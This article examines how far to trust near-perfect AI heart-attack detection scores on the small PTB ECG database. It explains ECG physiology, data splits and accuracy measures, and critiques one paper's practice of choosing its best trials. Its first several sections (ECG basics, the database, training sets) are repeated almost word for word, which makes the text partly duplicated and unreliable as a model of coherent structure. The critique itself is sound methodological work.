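# How far to trust clinical-level accuracy claims for AI ECG classifiers tested on small datasets

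## The electrocardiogram, the PTB database and the measures of accuracy

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, made through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to diagnose heart rhythm disorders and, in an emergency, to look for a heart attack. ECG machines have printed automatic readings for decades. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on ECG signals. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, and training adjusts them on labelled examples until the program's output matches the labels. Many of the resulting papers report that a network detects heart attacks as accurately as a cardiologist, often based on a few hundred patients, with about twenty in each test. How far to trust such a claim depends partly on medicine, since some heart attacks barely alter the ECG, and partly on how the researchers divided their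 data and counted correct answers.

### The ECG and the heart attack

For a standard ECG, a technician attaches ten wires, four to the limbs and six across the chest. The machine combines their voltages into twelve signals, called leads, and prints a strip ten seconds long, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work. Each lead is the voltage along one direction through the body. Six directions lie in a vertical plane and six in a horizontal one, as Cascino and Shea explain in *Electrocardiography*. Damage to one wall of the heart therefore tends to appear in only some leads.

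Every heartbeat produces the same sequence of deflections. The small P wave comes from activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex comes from activation of the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. The ST segment follows and is normally flat while the ventricular muscle is fully activated. The T wave then appears as the muscle recovers.

A myocardial infarction is the death of heart muscle cells after a prolonged shortage of blood flow (ischaemia). It usually happens when a fatty plaque in a coronary artery breaks open and a clot forms on it. It is commonly called a heart attack, but the European Society of Cardiology (2026) now describes heart attacks as one type of infarction, because heart muscle can also die when another illness deprives it of oxygen or when a heart procedure goes wrong.

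No single test settles the diagnosis. The current international criteria, which Mills, Newby and colleagues set out in the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), require a rise or fall in the blood level of troponin, a heart muscle protein, with at least one value above the 99th percentile of a healthy reference population. They also require evidence that ischaemia caused the injury, which can be symptoms, new ECG changes or suitable imaging findings. Mills and colleagues note that the ECG is often normal or inconclusive in infarction.

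ST elevation is the most important ECG change in an emergency. During the ST segment of a healthy heart, the ventricular muscle is all at roughly the same voltage, so little current flows and the trace is flat. Muscle short of blood (ischaemia) has a different voltage from the healthy muscle beside it, so current flows between them and shifts the segment off its baseline. In the computer simulation reported in *Ionic mechanisms of ST segment elevation in electrocardiogram during acute myocardial infarction*, the shift in severe ischaemia came from the border between ischaemic and healthy muscle. In milder ischaemia, differences between the inner and outer layers of the heart wall also contributed.

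The direction in which the ST segment shifts depends on how deep into the heart wall the ischaemia reaches. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a review of treatment delay, describes how injury begins in the innermost layer and spreads outwards. If a clot blocks a large artery completely, the ischaemia can extend through the full thickness of the wall, and the ST segment rises in the leads nearest that region. Ischaemia that stays in the inner layer tends to lower the segment across many leads. *ST segment depression*, a modelling study, states that the reasons for this are not firmly established.

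Doctors make a working diagnosis of ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) when the ST segment is elevated by at least 1 mm on the printout (0.1 millivolt) in two neighbouring leads. The patient then needs urgent treatment to reopen the artery. The threshold is higher for chest leads V2 and V3, between 1.5 and 2.5 mm depending on age and sex. An infarction without this elevation is called an NSTEMI.

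The rule misses many blocked arteries. According to Mashiah, Elbassel and Zornitzki (2026), in *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, the blockage may feed a region that the twelve leads cover poorly, the ECG may come too early or too late, side vessels may keep some blood flowing, or the artery may have reopened by itself. An infarction at the back of the heart, for example, may appear only as ST depression in the front leads unless someone places extra electrodes on the patient's back. Mills and colleagues estimate that up to one in four NSTEMI patients has an acutely blocked artery, and *The Irreversible March of Time* gives 25% to 33%. In a 2024 meta-analysis of three studies with 23,704 patients, also cited by Mashiah and colleagues, only 43.6% of patients with an acute blockage had ST elevation, while 96.5% of those without a blockage did not have it. False alarms have many causes, including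 inflammation around the heart and a harmless variant called early repolarisation.

The ECG signs of an infarction also change with time. In patients who arrive late, inverted T waves and deep or wide Q waves (downward dips at the start of the QRS complex) may already have replaced the ST shift. Q waves are usually permanent, though some fade over months or years. So a classifier that separates old infarctions from healthy hearts may rely on different features from those an emergency doctor needs in the first hour. And because some infarctions leave the ECG normal, a near-perfect detection rate from the ECG alone means that either nearly all the infarctions in the dataset happened to show on it, or the network found some other difference between the two groups.

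### The PTB Diagnostic ECG Database

Much of the research on automatic infarction detection uses the same collection of ECGs, the PTB database, compiled by Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB). Professor Michael Oeff collected the ECGs from patients and healthy volunteers at the cardiology department of the Benjamin Franklin university clinic in Berlin. PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological signals, published the database in September 2004.

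Bousseljot (2004), in *PTB Diagnostic ECG Database*, counts 549 records from 290 subjects, 209 men and 81 women, aged 17 to 87. A record is one continuous ECG recording, and a subject may have several. (Some papers give 294 subjects, as did the release note on PhysioNet's *PTB Diagnostic ECG Database* page (2004). The numbering does run to 294, but it skips four numbers.)

The recorder was a PTB prototype rather than a commercial hospital machine. It captured 15 signals at once, each at 1,000 samples per second. Twelve were the usual leads, and the other three were Frank leads, which follow the heart's electrical activity along three perpendicular axes. The recorder's voltage steps are so small that the 1 mm threshold for ST elevation spans 200 of them. The records are much longer than a hospital strip. They last from 32 to 120 seconds according to ECGBench, a software toolkit for ECG datasets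 whose developers recounted the collection from its files. Researchers often cut the records into short windows, which the classifier receives one at a time. A 115-second record yields eleven separate ten-second windows, all from the same person on the same occasion.

The subject counts below are Bousseljot's, and the record counts come from ECGBench.

| Diagnosis | Subjects | Records |
|---|---|---|
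| Myocardial infarction | 148 | 368 |
| Healthy control | 52 | 80 |
| Cardiomyopathy or heart failure | 18 | 20 |
| Bundle branch block | 15 | 17 |
| Dysrhythmia | 14 | 16 |
| Myocardial hypertrophy | 7 | 7 |
| Valvular heart disease | 6 | 6 |
| Myocarditis | 4 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 4 |
| No clinical summary | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 290 | 549 |

The diagnosis comes from the reason for admission given in each file's text header. Researchers use it as the reference standard, the answer they take as true when they score a classifier. ECGBench's developers found no subject whose records list different diagnoses. The label therefore describes the person more than the individual tracing, and a recording from the first day of an infarction has the same label as one from weeks later.

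The PTB database became the standard benchmark for good reasons. PTB released the data for research, teaching and "algorithmic benchmarking", and anyone may download them under an open licence. For a long time there were also few alternatives. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, observed that most open ECG datasets covered only a few hundred patients. Their PTB-XL is a far larger database that shares no records with the PTB database. Infarction is by far the largest group in the PTB database, and Zewdie and Xiong (2014), in *Fully Automated Myocardial Infarction Classification using Ordinary Differential Equations*, cited the number of infarction recordings as a distinguishing feature of the database. PhysioNet lists 94 publications that cite the database and warns that the list may be incomplete.

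Most of the other groups are too small to train on, so the usual task keeps only the 148 subjects with infarction (368 records) and the 52 healthy controls (80 records). Zewdie and Xiong's main experiment used exactly these records. This task is easier than the clinical one because the 90 excluded subjects include people with myocarditis, which can raise the ST segment, and people with bundle branch block or left ventricular hypertrophy, which make the standard ST criteria unreliable.

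### Training, validation and test sets

A network can reproduce the labels of its training examples without finding patterns that hold for new patients. Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts and tune the network's internal values on one of them, the training set.

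## The electrocardiogram, the PTB database and the measures of accuracy

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to diagnose disorders of heart rhythm and, in an emergency, to look for a heart attack. ECG machines have printed automatic readings for decades. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on ECG signals. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, which are tuned on labelled examples until its output matches the labels. Many papers report that a network detects heart attacks as accurately as a cardiologist, often based on a few hundred patients, with about twenty in each test. How far to trust such a claim depends partly on medicine, since some heart attacks barely alter the ECG, and partly on how the researchers divided their data and counted correct answers.

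### The ECG and the heart attack

For a standard ECG, a technician attaches ten wires, four to the limbs and six across the chest. The machine combines their voltages into twelve signals, called leads, and prints a ten-second strip, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work. Each lead is the voltage along one direction through the body. Six directions lie in a vertical plane and six in a horizontal one, as Cascino and Shea explain in *Electrocardiography*. Damage to one wall of the heart therefore tends to appear in some leads and not in others.

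Every heartbeat produces the same sequence of deflections. The small P wave appears when the atria, the heart's upper chambers, activate. The tall, narrow QRS complex appears when the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, activate. Next comes the ST segment, a normally flat stretch during which the ventricular muscle is fully active. The T wave follows as the muscle recovers.

A myocardial infarction is the death of heart muscle cells after a prolonged shortage of blood flow (ischaemia). Usually a fatty plaque in a coronary artery breaks open and a clot forms on it. The everyday name is "heart attack", but the European Society of Cardiology (2026) now describes heart attacks as one type of infarction, because heart muscle can also die when another illness deprives it of oxygen or a heart procedure goes wrong.

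The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current international criteria for the diagnosis. The blood level of troponin, a heart muscle protein, must rise or fall, with at least one value higher than in 99% of a healthy reference population. There must also be evidence that ischaemia caused the injury, which can be symptoms, new ECG changes or suitable findings on imaging. The ECG is therefore only part of the evidence, and Mills and colleagues note that it is often normal or inconclusive in infarction.

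ST elevation is the ECG change that matters most in an emergency. In a healthy heart, all the ventricular muscle is at roughly the same voltage during the ST segment, so little current flows and the trace is flat. Muscle short of blood (ischaemic muscle) is at a different voltage from the healthy muscle around it, so current flows between them and shifts the segment off its baseline. *Ionic mechanisms of ST segment elevation in electrocardiogram during acute myocardial infarction*, a computer simulation study, traced the shift in severe ischaemia to the border between ischaemic and healthy muscle. In milder ischaemia, differences between the layers of the heart wall contributed too.

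Whether the ST segment rises or falls depends on how deep into the heart wall the ischaemia reaches. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a review of treatment delay, describes how injury begins in the innermost layer and spreads outwards. If a clot blocks a large artery completely, the ischaemia can extend through the full thickness of the wall, and the ST segment rises in the leads nearest that region. Ischaemia that stays in the inner layer tends to lower the segment across many leads. *ST segment depression*, a modelling study, describes the reasons for this as not firmly established.

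Doctors make a working diagnosis of ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) when two neighbouring leads show new ST elevation of at least 1 mm on the printout, which is 0.1 millivolt. The patient then needs urgent treatment to reopen the artery. The threshold is higher in chest leads V2 and V3, between 1.5 and 2.5 mm depending on age and sex. An infarction without the elevation is called an NSTEMI.

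The rule misses many blocked arteries. Mashiah, Elbassel and Zornitzki (2026), in *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, give several reasons: the artery may feed a region that the twelve leads cover poorly, the ECG may be taken too early or too late, side vessels may keep some blood flowing, or the artery may have reopened by itself. An infarction at the back of the heart may appear only as ST depression in the front leads unless someone places extra electrodes on the patient's back. Mills and colleagues report that up to one in four NSTEMI patients has an acutely blocked artery, and *The Irreversible March of Time* gives 25% to 33%. Mashiah and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of three studies with 23,704 patients, in which only 43.6% of patients with an acute blockage had ST elevation and 96.5% of those without a blockage had none. False alarms have many causes, including inflammation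 around the heart and a variant called early repolarisation.

The ECG signs of an infarction also change with time. In patients who arrive late, inverted T waves and deep or wide Q waves (downward dips at the start of the QRS complex) may already have replaced the ST shift. Q waves are usually permanent, though some fade over months or years. So a classifier that separates old infarctions from healthy hearts may rely on quite different features from those an emergency doctor needs in the first hour. And because some infarctions leave the ECG normal, a near-perfect detection rate from the ECG alone means that either nearly all the infarctions in the data happened to be visible, or the network found some other difference between the infarction and healthy groups.

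### The PTB Diagnostic ECG Database

Much of the research on automatic infarction detection uses the PTB database, a collection of ECGs compiled by the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute. Professor Michael Oeff collected the ECGs from patients and healthy volunteers at the cardiology department of the Benjamin Franklin university clinic in Berlin. PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological signals, published the database in September 2004.

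Bousseljot (2004), in *PTB Diagnostic ECG Database*, counts 549 records from 290 subjects, 209 men and 81 women, aged 17 to 87. A record is one continuous ECG recording, and a subject may have several. (Some papers give 294 subjects, as did the release note on PhysioNet's *PTB Diagnostic ECG Database* page (2004). The numbering does run to 294, but it skips four numbers.)

The recorder, a non-commercial PTB prototype, captured 15 signals at once, each at 1,000 samples per second. These were the usual twelve leads plus three Frank leads, which follow the heart's electrical activity along three perpendicular axes. The voltage steps are fine enough that the 1 mm threshold for ST elevation spans 200 of them. The records are much longer than a hospital strip, lasting from 32 to 120 seconds according to ECGBench, a software toolkit for ECG datasets whose developers made their own count from the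 collection's files. Researchers often cut the records into short windows, which the classifier receives one at a time. A 115-second record yields eleven separate ten-second windows, all from the same person on the same occasion.

The subject counts below are Bousseljot's, and the record counts come from ECGBench.

| Diagnosis | Subjects | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 148 | 368 |
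| Healthy control | 52 | 80 |
| Cardiomyopathy or heart failure | 18 | 20 |
| Bundle branch block | 15 | 17 |
| Dysrhythmia | 14 | 16 |
| Myocardial hypertrophy | 7 | 7 |
| Valvular heart disease | 6 | 6 |
| Myocarditis | 4 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 4 |
| No clinical summary | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 290 | 549 |

The diagnosis comes from the reason-for-admission line in each file's text header. Researchers use it as the reference standard, the answer they treat as correct when scoring a classifier. ECGBench's developers found no subject whose records give different diagnoses. The label therefore describes the person more than the individual tracing, and a recording from the first day of an infarction would have the same label as one made weeks later.

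The PTB database became a standard benchmark partly because PTB released it for research, teaching and "algorithmic benchmarking", under an open licence that lets anyone download it. It also had few alternatives for a long time. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, observed that most open ECG datasets covered only a few hundred patients. Their own PTB-XL is far larger and shares no records with the PTB database. Infarction is by far the largest group in the PTB database, and Zewdie and Xiong (2014), in *Fully Automated Myocardial Infarction Classification using Ordinary Differential Equations*, described it as the PhysioNet database with the most infarction recordings. PhysioNet lists 94 publications that cite the PTB database and warns that the list may be incomplete.

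Most of the other groups are too small to train on, so the usual task keeps only the 148 subjects with infarction and the 52 healthy controls, who have 368 and 80 records respectively. Zewdie and Xiong's two-class experiment used this same set. The task is easier than clinical diagnosis because the 90 subjects it leaves out include some with conditions that complicate interpretation of the ST segment. Myocarditis can raise the ST segment, and the standard ST criteria do not apply in left bundle branch block or left ventricular hypertrophy.

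### Training, validation and test sets

A network can reproduce the labels of its training examples without having found anything that holds for new patients. Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts, and one such division is called a split. They tune the network's internal values on the training set and use the validation set for choices such as when to stop training or which of several designs to keep. They should use the test set only at the end, to calculate the score. Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training, and it makes the score too high. One way to cause it is to keep whichever design does best on the test set.

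The PTB files include no official training/test split, so each team makes its own, often by cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, researchers divide the data into ten equal parts, hold one out as the test fold and train on the other nine. They repeat this until every part has been the test fold once, then average the ten scores. With 200 subjects, each test fold holds 20 people, about 15 with infarction and 5 healthy.

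The way records are assigned to folds matters as much as the number of folds. In a record-wise split, researchers assign each record separately, so a patient's records may end up in both the training and test sets. In a patient-wise (or inter-patient) split, all of a patient's records go into the same set. The choice matters a great deal in this database because 113 of the 290 subjects have more than one record. (Bousseljot gives a maximum of five per subject, ECGBench seven.) If a patient has two records and all records are assigned at random to ten folds, then when one is in the test fold, there is about a 90% chance that the other is available for training. With three records, the chance that at least one of the other two is available for training is about 99%. The network may then score well by matching the test record to a patient whose records it has already processed. Zewdie and Xiong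 describe their ten folds as a random partition of the sample and mention no rule for keeping each patient's records together, whereas ECGBench supplies folds grouped by patient.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

A confusion matrix sets a classifier's outputs against the reference standard. Here is an invented one for a single test fold of 20 people.

| | Output: infarction | Output: healthy |
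|---|---|---|
| 15 patients with infarction | 14 | 1 |
| 5 healthy controls | 1 | 4 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, here 14 of 15, or 93%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 4 of 5, or 80%. The figures of 43.6% and 96.5% for ST elevation were its sensitivity and specificity for detecting a blocked artery.

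Youden's J, which bears the name of the statistician William Youden, combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

In the example, J is 0.93 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.73. A perfect classifier has a J of 1. One that flags people at random has an expected J of 0, however many it flags, because it flags the sick and the healthy at the same rate. For ST elevation as a sign of a blocked artery, J is about 0.40.

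All these numbers depend on a threshold. A network usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as "infarction". Lowering the threshold catches more infarctions but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with infarction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy control, with ties counting half. Random scores give an area of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

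The area under the ROC curve depends on information that the confusion matrix lacks. The 15 patients and 5 controls above form 75 patient-control pairs, and the matrix shows who scored higher in only 57 of them: the patient in 56 and the control in 1. Depending on the other 18 pairs, the area could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.99.

Accuracy has a further weakness, which is serious on the PTB task. It is a weighted average:

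accuracy = (share with infarction × sensitivity) + (share healthy × specificity)

A program that always outputs "infarction" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its accuracy is the share of infarctions in the data, which is 74% by patient (148 of 200) and 82% by record (368 of 448). The share is higher by record because the subjects with infarction have about 2.5 records each and the controls about 1.5. In both cases J is 0 and the area under the ROC curve is 0.5.

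Labelling every case an infarction, without reading any ECGs, would therefore give an accuracy of 74% by patient or 82% by record. A classifier that flagged every infarction but also half of the healthy controls would be of little use for confirming an infarction, yet its accuracy would be 87% by patient and 91% by record. One that correctly classified 80% of the infarction records and 80% of the healthy ones would have a J of 0.6, but its accuracy would be 80%, lower than if it had labelled every record an infarction.

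Baseline accuracy also depends on the population. Mashiah and colleagues cite a study of 24,511 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain, of whom 1.9% had an infarction from a blocked artery. Always answering "no blockage" would have been right for 98.1% of them. An accuracy of 90% is well above the baseline on the PTB task, but it would be well below the baseline for these patients.

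## Scores reported on the PTB database and how the best-known one was obtained

Nearly all published accuracies for infarction detection on the PTB database are above the 82% that a program would get by labelling every record an infarction. *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram* (Xiong, Lee and Chan, 2022) reviews 59 studies, 47 of which used this database. Most of the accuracies in its tables are above 90%, and more than a dozen are above 99%. One of the lowest, 81%, comes from the harder task of distinguishing 148 infarction records from 141 others. The database has only 80 healthy records, so at least 61 of those 141 must have come from people with some other diagnosis or with none on file.

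### The published range

Reasat and Shahnaz (2017) reported one of the lower accuracies, 84.54%, in *Detection of Inferior Myocardial Infarction using Shallow Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used three leads and included only the database's 30 patients with an infarction in the lower wall of the heart and its 52 healthy controls. They trained their network on 81 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each person had been the test case.

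*End-to-End Deep Residual Learning with Dilated Convolutions for Myocardial Infarction Detection* (2019) reports the highest score, 99.99%. This is the average over five splits of 174 subjects, for a network that also identifies which part of the heart the infarction affects. Each subject was in only one set, so shared patients cannot explain the score. But it is hard to reconcile with other work. Xiong and colleagues list two networks that located infarctions in new patients with accuracies of only 55.74% and 62.94%, although the number of locations varies between studies, which may explain some of the gap. *A Multi-Domain Feature Fusion CNN for Myocardial Infarction Detection and Localization* (2025) reports a similar score of 99.98% on new patients. That study had too few patients in some infarction categories to set aside a validation set, and its score is not purely a PTB score because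 it added patients from PTB-XL.

Ahnaf, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) report a more recent near-perfect result in *Towards Myocardial Infarction Diagnosis*, where their best network misclassified 1 image out of 7,000. They plotted four-second stretches of the PTB signals as images, then made extra versions by zooming, cropping, blurring and changing the brightness. They divided the images into sets only after making these versions, and they describe no rule for keeping each patient's images in the same set. The training set alone held 42,955 images, nearly 100 for every infarction or healthy record in the database. Some of the 7,000 images could easily have had a blurred copy in the training set, so the result is weak evidence about new patients.

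Zewdie and Xiong reported 98.3% using ten random folds. Strodthoff and Strodthoff (2018), in *Detecting and interpreting myocardial infarction using fully convolutional neural networks*, got a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 89.7% using ten patient-wise folds. They ranked their networks by Youden's J rather than by accuracy.

Readers often cannot tell which kind of split produced a score. When Strodthoff and Strodthoff looked for earlier results to compare with their own, they found only two papers with cross-validated scores from patient-wise splits, one of them by Reasat and Shahnaz. Most of the rest, they write, either gave no cross-validated score or had leakage, usually because the researchers had assigned records to folds without regard to the patient. Xiong and colleagues include the type of split in their tables, but 39 of the 53 entries are "NR", for not reported. At least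 two of those are mistakes, since Reasat and Shahnaz describe a patient-wise split in their abstract, as do Strodthoff and Strodthoff. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review of ECG networks for many diseases, still describes studies that split their data by date, by recording or simply by "dataset", without stating whether one patient could be in two sets. The type of split can greatly affect the score. *Algorithms for automated diagnosis of cardiovascular diseases based on ECG data*, another review, cites a PTB method that scored 99.71% when the training and test sets shared patients and 85.82% when they did not.

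### How Gupta and colleagues tested their network

*Deep Learning for Cardiologist-level Myocardial Infarction Detection in Electrocardiograms* (Gupta, Huerta and colleagues, 2019, revised 2020) reports an accuracy of 99.43% on a record-wise split and 97.83% on a patient-wise one. Gupta, Huerta and colleagues describe both as cardiologist-level, though they tested no cardiologists. The paper is unusually open about its methods, so a reader can follow the whole calculation.

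Gupta and colleagues adapted ConvNetQuake, a convolutional network that seismologists had designed to detect earthquakes. It slides small filters along a signal, so it can respond to a pattern wherever it occurs. It also accepts several channels at once, which suits an ECG. The adapted version has eight layers. Its input is a ten-second window from a random point in a record, usually with two leads, and the only preparation is to put the leads on a common scale. Because infarction records outnumbered the others, Gupta and colleagues drew equal numbers of windows from the two classes.

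For each trial, they randomly split the data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and started the network from new random values. They call 100 such trials "100-fold cross-validation", but the term does not fit, because they drew a new test set for each trial and some records were tested more often than others.

A tenth of the 448 infarction and healthy records is about 45, of which roughly 37 would show an infarction and 8 would be healthy. The paper does not state whether the test windows were also half infarction and half healthy, but its figures imply that they were. It reports a sensitivity of 99.40%, a specificity of 99.45% and a precision (the share of "infarction" outputs that are correct) of 99.46%. With that sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 99.88% if 82% of the test windows came from infarction records, and 99.45% if half of them did. The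 baseline for this experiment is therefore about 50% rather than 82%, which makes the network's accuracy more impressive. However, about 8 healthy records then supply half of the test windows, so if the network misreads every window from one of them, accuracy falls by about 6 points.

### From 94.67% to 99.43%

The table below presents the experiment in order. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual trial scores spread around their average. V6 is a left-sided chest lead, lead II is a limb lead, and Vz is one of the three Frank leads.

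| Stage | Leads | Trials | Average accuracy | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-wise, single leads | Each of 15 | 20 per lead | 82.68% to 91.13% | 3.12 to 6.74 |
| Record-wise, best pair | V6, Vz | 100 | 94.67% | 4.04 |
| Best 50 of those 100 | V6, Vz | 50 | 97.91% | 1.60 |
| Best 20 of those 100 | V6, Vz | 20 | 99.43% | 0.47 |
| One split that had scored well | V6, Vz | 100 | 99.89% | 0.43 |
| Patient-wise, best pair | V6, Vz | Not stated | 96.47% | 0.51 |
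| Patient-wise, three leads | V6, Vz, II | 10 | 97.83% | 0.56 |

To choose the pair, Gupta and colleagues took the five leads that scored best individually and tested all ten possible pairs, with 20 trials each. V6 and Vz had the highest median accuracy, 94.57%, about one point above the next pair. The team then ran the 100 trials on V6 and Vz to get a more precise estimate, and the average was 94.67%.

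The headline figure is the average of the 20 highest-scoring trials out of those 100. The researchers also use it to compare their network with earlier work, and report beating the previous best, 98.59%, by "almost one full percent". If they had used the average of all 100 trials, their network would have ranked ninth of the thirteen entries with a listed accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues also write that the other studies in that comparison do not explicitly mention which kind of split they used. This is wrong for Reasat and Shahnaz and for Strodthoff and Strodthoff, and elsewhere in the same paper Gupta and colleagues describe Reasat and Shahnaz's approach as "subject-oriented". The comparison therefore lists a record-wise average of selected trials in the same column as a score obtained by testing on each of 82 people in turn, with that person's data kept out of training.

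### The argument for leaving out poor splits

Gupta and colleagues defend the selection by arguing that, in a database this small, a random split will fairly often produce a test set whose make-up differs from that of the training set. If most of the patients with a rare type of infarction land in the test set, for example, the network has very few examples of that type to learn from, and its failures reflect that shortage more than any weakness in its design. Such mismatches would be rare in a larger database. On this view, results from the poor splits don't show what the model is capable of, and leaving them out gives a fairer picture of it.

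They also ran an experiment that supports part of this. A trial might score badly because of an unlucky split or unlucky starting values. To distinguish the two, they retrained the network 100 times on one split where it had done well, using new random starting values each time. The average score was 99.89% and the median was 100%. Starting values therefore made very little difference on that split, so most of the spread in the original 100 trials probably came from which records fell into which set.

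They identified poor splits by ranking the trials by test score, and they report no measurement of how well the training and test sets matched. A test set can produce a low score because it differs from the training set or because it contains difficult cases, such as an infarction that barely alters the ECG. Selecting by score removes both kinds of split and keeps those whose test cases happened to be easy. In a record-wise split, some cases may be easy because the test patients have other records in the training set.

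The experiment with a fixed split cannot show which explanation is right, because every restart would score well if the test cases were easy. Gupta and colleagues do not report a matching run of 100 trials on a low-scoring split, or a comparison of the people in high-scoring and low-scoring splits.

Mismatched splits could have been dealt with without looking at the scores, for example by comparing the age, sex and infarction site of the people in each set before training and redrawing any split that was badly uneven. Strodthoff and Strodthoff did something similar when they spread the infarction sites evenly over their ten folds in advance, and they then counted every fold.

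The numbers also fit poorly with the idea of a few bad splits. Gupta and colleagues write that the overall statistics were "dragged down by a few models which performed very poorly". A few very low scores would pull the average below the median. For example, if 5 of 100 trials had scored 70% and the other 95 about 96%, the average would be 94.7% and the median about 96%. In the actual trials, both are 94.67%.

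The reported averages are 94.67% for all 100 trials and 97.91% for the best 50, so the other 50 must have averaged 91.43%. The reported standard deviations imply a standard deviation of about 3 points within that lower half. A single trial at 70% would account for all of that variation, so no trial can have scored much below 70%, and most of the lower half must have scored fairly close to 91%. The 80 trials outside the headline average had a mean of 93.48% and look like ordinary results for this network.

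Selection alone would produce nearly the whole improvement. If scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the averages of the best half and the best fifth are:

best half = mean + 0.80 × SD

best fifth = mean + 1.40 × SD

With a mean of 94.67% and an SD of 4.04, the best half of the trials would average 97.9%, which is what Gupta and colleagues report. The best fifth would average 100.3%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the real scores must cluster below that limit, and an average of 99.43% is about what one would expect. The calculation does not assume that some splits are better than others, so it would give the same result if the trials differed only by luck.

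The top of any ranking is less spread out than the whole, yet Gupta and colleagues also treat the smaller spread among the best trials as evidence of "consistent strong performance". In a normal distribution, the SD of the best half is about 60% of the original SD, and that of the best fifth is about 47%. The spread here is reduced further because scores can't exceed 100%.

The argument would be more persuasive if it claimed only that the design might reach 99% with more data. That is plausible, and a larger database could test it. A claim about diagnosis is different, because a hospital cannot leave out patients who differ from the training set. The average of all 100 trials, 94.67%, at least includes the trials in which such patients appeared. Even that figure may be too high for new patients, because the split was record-wise.

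### The patient-wise result

The other headline figure, 97.83%, should in principle be the better guide to performance on new patients because it comes from patient-wise splits. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their procedure with these splits, V6 and Vz were again the best pair, at 96.47%, followed by lead II with Vz at 95.73%. Combining the three leads raised the average over ten trials to 97.83%.

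They note that the patient-wise results are lower than the record-wise ones, which they expect because a record-wise split may leak information. But the patient-wise results are lower only than those of the best record-wise trials. For the same two leads, the patient-wise average of 96.47% is 1.8 points higher than the record-wise average over all 100 trials. Removing a source of leakage should not make the task easier, so something else must have differed between the two experiments.

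They may have selected among the patient-wise trials as well. They write that they replicated the record-wise procedure, which could include picking the best results, and they do not say how many trials the figures for pairs are based on. The three-lead network's SD of 0.56 would fit with selection, since it is only a seventh of the record-wise SD even though the test sets held only about 20 people. They may also have varied the starting values more than the splits. The paper does not give enough detail to tell, though their code is public.

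Gupta and colleagues also compared many combinations of leads and reported the accuracy of the best one as their result. They do not say whether they chose it on the validation sets. If they chose it by its test score instead, that is a form of leakage, and the 97.83% may be somewhat too high even if the ten trials were not selected.

### Which leads matter

Gupta and colleagues also report that V6, Vz and II are the critical leads for detecting an infarction. This finding can be checked against an earlier version of the work, a two-page preprint that three of the four authors, Gupta, Huerta and Moussa (2019), posted in September 2019 under the same title. They used the same database and a network also based on ConvNetQuake, but named leads I and II as critical and reported 99.15% for that pair.

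The single-lead results differ greatly between the two versions. Ranks are out of 15 leads.

| Lead | Accuracy in the preprint | Rank | Average accuracy in the revised paper | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V6 | 95.52% | 1 | 90.84% | 2 |
| V5 | 92.80% | 2 | 91.13% | 1 |
| II | 92.73% | 3 | 89.32% | 5 |
| I | 91.81% | 4 | 82.68% | 15 |
| Vz | 66.01% | 15 | 89.41% | 4 |

Lead I, one of the two critical leads in the preprint, ranked last in the revised paper. Vz ranked last in the preprint but was part of every headline result in the revised paper. Across all 15 leads, the rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. V5, V6 and II rank near the top both times, so their high positions may reflect a real effect. The rest of the ranking looks mostly like noise.

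The preprint gives one accuracy for each lead or pair, with no SD or number of trials. Some odd results suggest that these were single runs. For example, leads II and V5 each scored nearly 93% alone but only 79.47% together. The revised paper clearly improves on this by averaging 20 trials for each single-lead figure, but those trials have SDs of 3 to 7 points, and all 15 averages lie within 8.5 points of each other.

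Other researchers using the PTB database have ranked the leads differently. Zewdie and Xiong got their best single-lead accuracy, 97.01%, from lead III, although all twelve leads were within two percentage points of each other. Strodthoff and Strodthoff tested leads I, II and III separately and found that lead III was clearly the weakest.

Using Vz also creates a practical problem, because it is one of the Frank leads, which a standard hospital ECG does not include. Strodthoff and Strodthoff left these leads out of their main network for this reason, even though adding them raised Youden's J from 0.827 to 0.878. Both of Gupta and colleagues' main networks need Vz, so neither could run directly on the twelve-lead ECG that cardiologists normally read.

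Accounts differ on which network scored 99.43%. The paper's results give that score for a network using two leads, V6 and Vz, and include no record-wise test of a three-lead network. The abstract of a senior thesis with the same title (Gupta, 2020) gives it for a network using V6, Vz and II.

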